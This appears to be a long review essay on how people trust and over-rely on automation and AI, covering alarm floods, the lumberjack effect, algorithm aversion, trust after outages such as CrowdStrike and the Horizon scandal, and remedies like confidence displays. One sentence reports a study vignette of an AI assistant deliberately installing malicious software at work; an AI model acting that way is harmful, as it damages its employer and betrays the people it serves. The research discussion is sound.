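An alarm flood differs from the cry-wolf problem because most of its alarms may be true. One blocked column can push dozens of temperatures, levels and pressures past their limits, and each resulting alarm is correct. Operators then have too little time to respond, even if they trust the alarms. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, anything above two alarms a minute creates a growing backlog, which more accurate alarms wouldn't shorten. The regulator's guidance, in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, therefore says that every alarm should be useful to the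 operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time to carry it out.

The wrong valve reading was a more ordinary case of misplaced trust. A person who believes the valve is open will look for the trouble elsewhere. Operators might have caught the error by comparing the reading with the flow through the valve or the level in the column. But each comparison takes time, and a flood of alarms can leave operators too little time to make it.

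Milford Haven was a single accident with several causes, including the changes to the plant and the poor maintenance. It can't show how often operators cope with alarm floods, because the floods they handle successfully seldom lead to a public inquiry.

### Does more automation always make its failures worse?

If operators handle failures badly because automation has taken over their work, they should do worse when it does more of that work. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens and Manzey, tested it by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if it did more of a given step or took over later steps, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

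The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and correlated the degree of automation with performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it got worse each time. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the rankings depended on which differences were statistically significant. The averages therefore show how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people did.

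The second average comes from only nine experiments. As automation increased, performance after a breakdown got worse in five of them, stayed essentially the same in three, and improved modestly in one.

Onnasch and colleagues found a much stronger pattern when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. This shift had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if taking over after a failure is a serious concern. Six experiments included this shift, but according to the published figures, only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group. One was Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). The recommendation is plausible, since choosing actions keeps people in practice, but −0.90 makes the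 evidence look stronger than it is.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures manually in one condition, and in three others a computerised system did progressively more of the work. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse than the others, and on one measure they were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

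Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the model in the same journal in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They point out that the valve failed but the computerised procedures kept working. Working procedures should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so good performance with more automation doesn't contradict the model. A proper test would have the procedures recommend a wrong step or stop working. They also note that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews gained from automation in normal operation and lost when it failed.

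Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. A person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts. Such ratings are weak evidence, for the same reasons that ratings of trust are, but Jamieson and Skraaning's performance data didn't test the same question, so they had less reason to dismiss the ratings.

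The reply is convincing about what the nuclear study failed to test, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues say that question remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning had also argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from laboratory data. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since Metzger and Parasuraman's results with professional air traffic controllers were much as laboratory work would suggest. But it is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in students running a simulated spacecraft would be the same size in a nuclear crew.

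The dispute also depends on what counts as a failure of automation. In later work on airline accidents, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that such failures are more intricate than the ones researchers usually build into experiments. Under a strict definition, the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 and the control system at Milford Haven may not count as having failed, although each left operators with a false picture of what they were controlling. Most of the meta-analysis's evidence about failures concerns people who had to take over a task by hand, whereas FirstEnergy's operators didn't know there was anything to take over.

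## What does a conspicuous outage or accident do to later trust?

After a blackout or a crash, people who had never thought about the software involved learn that it can fail. They may report trusting it less, use it less, or start to distrust similar systems, and each change may fade within an hour or last for years. Experiments have measured all of these reactions, but seldom for longer than one session. Records of real events cover longer periods, but most include only opinions or only sales.

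### Abandoning a forecaster that is better than you

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments. Its title refers to people's reluctance to use algorithms that outperform human forecasters. In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make 15, some did both, and some did neither. All of them then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

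People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. The pattern was the same when people predicted how US states ranked in airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecast, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could be due to chance.

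The model was not reliable by engineering standards. In the first study, it would have earned $1.78 of a possible $10, so fewer than one in five of its forecasts were within five percentiles of the actual result. Participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built it, and they were right to think less of it after seeing how it performed. Their mistake was to prefer their own forecasts, which would have earned $1.38. After watching the model, people were about equally confident in it and in the human, but most chose the human.

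Dietvorst and colleagues also gave their participants an all-or-nothing choice, but an operator who loses some trust in a diagnostic aid can keep using it and check it more often, which is usually the better response.

### Limits on algorithm aversion

Logg (2019) points out that researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. People also reject good advice for other reasons. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 45% of the public, and nearly the same share of respondents from the US military academy at West Point, failed to follow an algorithm's correct advice, although the study did not set out to show them a failure first. Low use after an accident is therefore weak evidence of the accident's effect unless use before it is also known.

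The strongest challenge to the 2015 paper comes from *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, in which Lin analysed 221,000 decisions by patients about how much insulin to take. Patients reduced their use of a dosing algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased it after a mistake of their own, which is the opposite of what that paper would predict. In a laboratory experiment, people who made a single choice were harder on the algorithm than on themselves, but the reverse was true of people who chose repeatedly, which may explain why the results differ.

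Pilots and control-room operators also make repeated decisions, so the insulin data are probably the better guide to their behaviour. But patients soon feel the effects of a bad dose, whereas an operator may never find out that skipping a check was a mistake.

The size of the errors also matters. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human forecaster's got larger. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. For most commercial software that assumption is partly wrong, because its makers can repair the fault.

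Explaining a failure can also change how people react to it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when reliance was unwarranted. A company that publishes a clear account of an outage may therefore win back customers even if it has not made another outage less likely.

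Evidence from generative AI suggests that people can react too little to errors as well as too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

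A participant who cared only about average winnings should have bid 50 cents times the tool's chance of success. The bids therefore correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Four extra errors lowered bids by only six cents, although they lowered the tool's value by 20 cents if the new tasks were like the old ones. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. That would explain low bids in every group, but it doesn't explain as well why the groups differed so little. Failures on easy diagrams ought to be more surprising than failures on hard ones, but they did not lower bids significantly more.

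### How long one bad error counts

A single error can dominate people's trust ratings if it is serious and recent. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI system classify 14 images, either as military operators looking for threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. In most groups the system wrongly flagged one harmless image. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.72 when a serious error came last and 3.35 when a minor error did.

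The differences were significant only in the military scenario, where a minor error at the end did not lower trust compared with no error. Participants rated the system right after the final image, so those who saw the error last had no later correct answers to reassure them. The study measured immediate reactions through ratings and did not measure use of the system.

Trust recovered after a near miss in trials that Jaguar Land Rover ran with a driverless pod (Proctor, 2023, *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*). Each person in two groups of 25 took nine four-minute rides alone, at about six miles an hour. On one ride the pod drove at what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres short and lost all power. In the group that had this near miss on the fifth ride, trust fell sharply, recovered on the next ride, and by the seventh was higher than before the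 incident. The other group had it on the first ride and needed about seven rides to regain their initial level of trust. After nine rides the two groups reported the same level of trust.

Proctor suggests that people who had already had four good rides could treat the incident as a glitch. If that holds more widely, an accident should do more lasting damage to trust in a new technology than in an old one. However, the groups were small, and nobody asked the passengers again weeks later. The passengers also had to keep riding to complete the trial, which gave them evidence that the system worked. People who stop using a system get no such evidence, and Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* reports the same of people who ignore an algorithm's advice.

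### One bad gauge

Distrust can spread to equipment that has never failed. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form one estimate for the pair. In their fuller 2010 account, an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one beside it.

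With only two gauges, the bad aid makes up half the system, so people can easily judge both aids as one. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Applying the compliance reliance model to system wide trust theory*, used eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, but the bad aid still made people depend less on the other seven. Its false alarms reduced that dependence more than its misses did.

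Using a single reliability estimate for all eight gauges produces the largest error for the faulty one. Their average reliability is about 96%. Someone who applied that figure to every gauge would underrate the seven good ones by four percentage points and overrate the faulty one by 26. So when a faulty device makes people distrust the others, they also trust the faulty one too much.

People don't always generalise in this way. The students who ran Manzey's simulated spacecraft learned which function of their aid had failed and kept trusting the other one. The two functions, noticing a fault and diagnosing it, may have been easier to tell apart than the gauges, which all did the same thing.

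In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 94 Americans into two groups and asked them to imagine a flight. The group told that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake gave lower trust ratings than the other group to both the masks and the aircraft's other automated devices. A second study, with 120 people, found a similar effect for a faulty fuel light in an imaginary rental car. It can be reasonable for passengers to suspect that an airline with faulty masks also neglects its flaps, since the same mechanics may maintain both. But these were ratings of imagined events by people who don't operate the equipment.

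News of a failure can also affect opinions of systems in other organisations. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) described mistakes in government work, such as the allocation of disability benefits, to participants. After an algorithm's mistake, people expected more mistakes of that kind from a different algorithm than they expected from a different official after an official's mistake. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike.

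In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told people about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. People formed a worse moral opinion of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a named human.

Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one system's failure to another depends on what the systems have in common. Two benefit agencies may well use unrelated software, so a failure at one is weak evidence about the other. Products built on the same component, however, can fail for the same reason on the same day.

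### Outages that cost few customers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike's financial reports allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after the outage.

Very few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. The company reported that it kept 97% of its existing subscription revenue (its gross retention) from August to October 2024, less than half a percentage point lower than before. Growth slowed more noticeably. The annual value of its subscriptions grew by 37% in the year to July 2023, 32% in the year to July 2024, and about 20% in the year after the outage. But growth was already slowing before the outage, and CrowdStrike compensated customers with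 free products, which would have reduced sales for a while even if nobody's trust had changed.

Distrust also takes time to affect retention. If contracts last two years on average, only about one customer in eight can leave in a given quarter without breaking a contract. Even if 10% of those left because of the outage, the company would lose little more than 1% of its customers that quarter. The number of customers who now test updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere would be a more useful measure, because sales figures don't show whether the customers who stayed learned from the failure.

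The effect of the late 2025 cloud outages on trust is even harder to judge. On October 20, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Microsoft's Azure had a large outage nine days later, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, had one on November 18. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 20% year over year in the third quarter and 24% in the fourth, when its outage occurred.

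These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but they don't show that the outage had no effect, because demand for AI computing was rising steeply. If distrust had cost Amazon 2% of its cloud revenue, growth without the outage would have been about 26.5%, and nobody outside the company could have detected the loss. Total revenue also can't show whether customers began to keep backups with a second provider.

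*Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026), a report from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, describes two smaller incidents in March 2026 in which engineers followed wrong advice from AI without verifying it. An engineer at Meta exposed sensitive internal data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. An Amazon engineer working on the company's shopping app caused an outage after an AI tool drew on an outdated source.

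In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey of data-centre managers, 40% named a reduction in human error as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025. Weinschenk does not link the decline to these incidents. The question also measured only opinion, so managers could be installing more AI even while expecting less from it.

### Why use can outlast trust

A customer can lose a great deal of trust in a supplier after an outage and still have good reason to stay. Suppose an outage leads a company to raise its estimate of its supplier's yearly chance of another from 1% to 5%. It puts a rival's chance at 3%, and each outage would cost it $5 million. Switching would save it an average of $500,000 over five years (0.02 × 5 × $5 million), so if moving costs $1 million, it should stay.

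In this example, distrust that spreads to other suppliers makes leaving less attractive. If the company also raises its estimate for the rival to 5%, switching saves it nothing. The outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare within a month may have given customers of each less reason to think they would be safer elsewhere.

The people who lose trust in software are often not the ones who choose it. An airline's check-in staff may have spent July 19, 2024 writing boarding passes by hand, but they don't buy the airline's security software. A nurse can't switch to another hospital's records system. In such cases, continued use of the software reflects the employer's decision, and the staff's distrust can show only in how they work, for example in extra checks or private paper records. Hardly anyone collects data on these practices after an outage.

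### Aircraft and driverless cars

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash, so passengers had no opportunity to avoid it. US regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel. A simple comparison of passenger numbers before and after therefore can't show how the crashes affected passengers' trust.

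In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from December 2020, more than half of American adults said they would be unlikely to fly on the aircraft after hearing about its safety problems. But many passengers don't know which model they are booked on, and changing a flight costs money. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders during the grounding, but the pandemic had left them with too many aircraft, and long delivery delays let some cancel without penalty. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020.

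The closest thing to data on passengers' behaviour comes from January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon because of a manufacturing fault unrelated to software. The travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding the model rose 15-fold, but without the starting figure we can't tell how common its use became. If one search in 10,000 had used the filter before, 15 in 10,000 did afterwards. A better test would compare how full the MAX and older 737s were on the same routes at the same fares.

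In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In surveys by the US motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the month after her death. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. The share was still 71% in early 2019, so if the accident caused the rise, most of the effect lasted into the following year.

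But fear had fallen 15 points in the same survey during 2017, with no comparably prominent event to explain it, so it evidently changes for other reasons too. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. That accident was also widely reported, but fear didn't rise afterward. AAA's figure was 68% at the start of 2023 and 66% at the start of 2024.

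The AAA survey mostly recorded the opinions of people who had never ridden in a self-driving car. Cruise's own passengers had little chance to show whether they would come back, because California suspended its permits three weeks after the accident. Its competitor Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo was adding cars and cities during that time, so its growth shows that enough people were willing to ride, but not how many stayed away.

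No published data for any of these cases follow the same people from before the event to well after it and record their opinions, their use of the system and how closely they check it. There is good laboratory evidence that trust falls after a visible failure. The evidence that people keep using systems from large suppliers is suggestive, and there is almost no evidence on whether they use them more carefully.

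### Horizon and the blame on users

Trust in software can also survive failures because people attribute them to somebody else. From 1999 the UK Post Office required its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran the branches make up these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

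Many sub-postmasters reported that the figures were wrong, and the helpline told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. They could see the failure but couldn't prove it, and the organisation that could have investigated it treated it as dishonesty. Each false shortfall was therefore counted as a user's dishonesty instead of a software failure. A record kept this way isn't evidence of reliability, even if it covers millions of transactions.

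*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) found something similar in a small experiment in which 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, their trust in the technician fell on all three measures, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. Participants had no strong reason to blame one rather than the other, whereas the Post Office would have undermined its past prosecutions by admitting faults in Horizon.

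"Trust" may not be the right word for the Post Office's attitude to Horizon. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams concluded in July 2025 that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of the system could produce false data. People who defend a system they know is faulty are not overtrusting it. Others in the organisation probably did believe what their colleagues told them, but the inquiry's evidence doesn't show how many people were in each group.

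The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England and Wales in 2024, months after a television drama made the case widely known. The Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025 because its replacement project had run into trouble, though by then hardly anyone can have been relying on the system out of trust.

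### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the sub-postmasters' position harder. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It considered the requirement burdensome and accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by people entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in April 2000, as the Post Office was finishing its rollout of Horizon.

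Since then, courts have applied an older common-law presumption, originally for mechanical instruments, that a device was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant raises a real doubt, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But the error logs that might raise such a doubt usually belong to the organisation that runs the system, and sub-postmasters had only the screen and the till as evidence.

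The Law Commission's view left out silent failures, which are neither obvious nor the user's fault. The presumption is also inadequate for a very reliable system, because a court needs to know how often a shortfall like the one before it turns out to be an error, and the overall failure rate doesn't show that. Suppose there are 12,000 branches and the software produces a false shortfall in one monthly branch account out of 10,000, or about 14 a year. If 14 sub-postmasters a year steal, about half of all shortfalls will be false, although the software is right 99.99% of the time.

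Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed. Restoring the old requirement would create problems because so many prosecutions now involve digital records, from text messages to breath tests. The ministry therefore asked whether a new rule should treat records from specialised systems such as Horizon differently from records from everyday devices.

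## What brings reliance closer to actual reliability?

People learn from an outage that a system can fail, but not how closely to check it afterwards. Employers and designers have tried warnings, training, better displays and changes to the work. A good remedy makes people reject more of a system's wrong output but not much more of its correct output.

When failures are rare, even a small rise in needless rejections matters. Suppose a system is wrong once in 100 uses, and a remedy raises the share of wrong outputs that people reject from 30% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 2% to 5%. In 10,000 uses, people would catch 30 more errors and reject about 300 more correct outputs. The remedy is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more than about ten times as much damage as a needless rejection. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 uses, an uncaught error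 has to do more than about 100 times as much damage as a needless rejection.

A change in rated trust can't show whether a remedy passes this test. A frightening warning could lower trust and make people suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. People can also change their ratings without changing their behaviour, or behave in ways that differ from their ratings. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one of them, from 2021, radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it supposedly came from AI, but relied on it anyway.

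### Telling people to be careful

The simplest remedy is to tell operators to check the aid. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs, one group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, which were always right. Another group was told that they must check. A third was also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

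The students told they could check followed 64% of the aid's wrong instructions. Those told they must check followed 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and those who learned about the errors followed 43%. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. It appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so students could not tell from it when to check.

Explaining the problem therefore seems to have reduced commission errors, but the evidence is only moderately strong. Judging from the group averages and their spread, chance alone would produce differences this large about 3% of the time. The much larger test statistic in Skitka's report is inconsistent with the averages reported there. The crew results also cover only the events on which the aid failed, so they don't show whether the trained students also rejected more correct instructions.

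None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check, whereas they have to watch the gauges constantly to catch an event the automation missed. That takes far more effort, and a lecture doesn't free up attention for it.

Learning about AI in general may not protect people either. In a 2024 study of 9,000 people that Romeo and Conti describe, those with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most relied on it about as much as they should. A short course might therefore leave people overconfident, although the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't test the effect of teaching them. The doctors in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had completed 20 hours of AI training. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains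 that the EU's AI Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias.

Adding a second person costs much more than adding a warning, and it made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found errors in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. A second person is more likely to help if they judge the evidence without knowing what the aid or their colleague concluded.

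### Making people answer for their decisions

Holding people accountable should help if they relax because they think the aid is responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with 181 non-pilots. Participants who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than those who didn't expect to justify anything.

But people who are told they will have to explain their accuracy also learn that accuracy is what counts. They may have tried harder because the goal was clear, in which case an employer could get the same result by stating the goal or paying for accuracy. To separate the effect of accountability from that of a clear goal, a study would need a group that has the same goal but doesn't have to answer to anyone.

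Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling airline pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found the same association in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. Careful people may feel more accountable to begin with, so an employer can't assume that more pressure would make careless people careful. Working pilots also answer for their decisions every day, so an experimenter may not be able to add much pressure.

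A more recent result also casts doubt on whether accountability helps. In a 2023 experiment described by Romeo and Conti, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility did not significantly affect how thoroughly they checked its recommendations, but telling them the AI could make mistakes led them to check more.

Accountability can also have drawbacks. People who expect blame for accepting a wrong answer, but not for rejecting a right one, have good reason to reject too many answers. In a control room, operators who must justify their work on one task may also give less attention to another that matters just as much.

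### Saying when the system is likely to be wrong

An operator can use an overall reliability figure to decide how much to check on average, but not which outputs to check. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on half of its cases and 61% on the other half. In 200 cases it will make 40 errors, 39 of them in the less reliable half. An operator who knows which half each case belongs to can check the 100 less reliable cases and have a chance to catch 39 errors, while one who checks 100 cases at random will come across only about 20.

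McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this idea on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current diagnosis. They had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response to the ice that wasn't working. Lee and See would say that the display improved the temporal specificity of the pilots' trust.

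A confidence display takes a little attention at a busy moment, and it helps only if the aid's confidence scores are well calibrated. If the aid assigns high confidence to its worst errors, the display will steer operators away from the outputs they most need to check.

Designers also have to choose which probability to show. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 students keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while a detector searched drone photographs for a person. The students had to leave the tracking display to look at the photographs. They did 50 trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time. About 30% of the trials contained a threat.

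One group learned the detector's overall share of right answers. A second learned its predictive values, meaning the chance that an alert was true and the chance that silence was. A third learned its hit rate (the share of threats it caught) and its correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless scenes in which it stayed silent). These are easily confused. The worse detector caught 87% of threats, but only 54% of its alerts were true. These are the results for that detector:

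| Information given | Rated trust (out of 100) | Silences accepted without looking | Detection accuracy | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 53 | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| Overall share right | 53 | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 59 | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

When this detector was silent, it was right 92% of the time. Students who knew this mostly accepted its silence, and their detection accuracy didn't suffer. Those who knew only the hit and correct-rejection rates looked at the photographs much more often, but their detection was no more accurate and they tracked the circle worse. Rated trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect of the type of information.

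The information helped students waste fewer checks, but it didn't significantly change how often they followed alerts without looking or how many threats they found. Predictive values also led to significantly higher total scores than hit and correct-rejection rates did, but not significantly higher than the overall share of right answers did.

If every silence looks the same and has an 8% chance of hiding a threat, people can't tell which silences to check. It is better for them to check either every silence or none, depending on how much they lose by checking. Du and colleagues suggest instead that if silence is right 92% of the time, people should accept it about 92% of the time, which doesn't follow. A detected threat was worth at most five points, so a check after silence earned at most 0.4 points on average. If the students lost more than that by leaving the tracking task, they should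 never have checked after a silence.

Predictive values are harder to supply than hit rates because they depend on how common the condition is. A manufacturer can measure a detector's hit rate in a laboratory, but each hospital or plant would have to work out the predictive values and update them as conditions change. The figures also apply only while the detector is running, and FirstEnergy's alarm software was not running.

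### Describing a system's limitations

Designers can also describe what a system does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a score for how familiar the case was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same skin could greatly change the prediction. The other groups saw good examples, bad examples, both or none.

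People who learned about the limitation rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but their overall trust in the AI did not differ significantly after adjustment for pre-existing differences. Whether the disclosure improved calibration depended on which measure of the AI's performance the ratings were compared with. It made no difference whether people saw good or bad examples.

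The 15 cases that a person happened to see seemed to matter far more, explaining about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But much of the 31% may come from how the gap is calculated. If everybody always answered 70%, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points. The cases would then explain all of the variation in the gap, even if nobody had noticed how well the AI was doing. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw ratings.

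Participants never learned which lesions were cancerous, so it isn't surprising that their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. Because they only gave ratings, the study also doesn't show whether someone who knows about the blurring problem would reject a wrong prediction from a blurred photograph, which is the purpose of the disclosure.

Stressing a system's weaknesses can also lead people to underestimate it. In a 2022 experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from relying on it, but underestimated what it could do. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors.

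### Explanations that make checking easier

In the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explaining an AI's answers mostly failed to help people catch its mistakes, although many designers hope it will. Explanations often increased trust without improving decisions, and some made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In a 2021 study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. But in a 2024 study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, complex explanations added to people's mental load and were hard to use.

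People can treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. Most of the dermatology doctors who abandoned right answers because of CORA thought that at least one of its citations supported its answer. To check whether a citation supports an answer, a doctor has to read the passage and apply it to the patient, which may take as long as answering the question unaided.

Explanations seem to reduce overreliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. That is the conclusion of a 2023 study in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. If the AI draws its route, people can check whether the line crosses a wall instead of solving the maze themselves. The harder the maze, the more work this saves. A heat map on a mammogram doesn't allow this kind of check, because it shows which area influenced the AI but not whether that area contains cancer.

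The formula for when a check is worth making gives the same result. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile if the software failed more often than once in 5,400 uses. An explanation that cut the check to 20 seconds, and left it just as good at exposing errors, would make it worthwhile down to one failure in 32,400. If the explanation took three minutes to read, the software would have to fail more often before checking was worthwhile. An explanation would also do harm if people felt they had checked the answer when they had only read the AI's argument for it.

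### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before the computer's answer can influence them. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment in which 199 participants chose substitute ingredients for meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it. These requirements reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with explanations, and people did about equally well when the AI was right.

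Participants liked and trusted these designs less because they took more effort. An employer who chose software based on staff preference would probably pick the version that led to more errors. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so these designs may be least helpful to the staff most inclined to accept whatever the screen shows.

Specialists who decide first can become too attached to their own answers. A 2023 study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists compared showing them the AI's answer before and after they made their own diagnosis. Showing it first improved diagnostic accuracy overall but gave wrong advice more influence. When the doctors decided first, some stuck with their own judgment against the AI, and others became too trusting once the AI had agreed with them. In the CORA study, every doctor answered before seeing the system's choice, but this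 didn't prevent overreliance.

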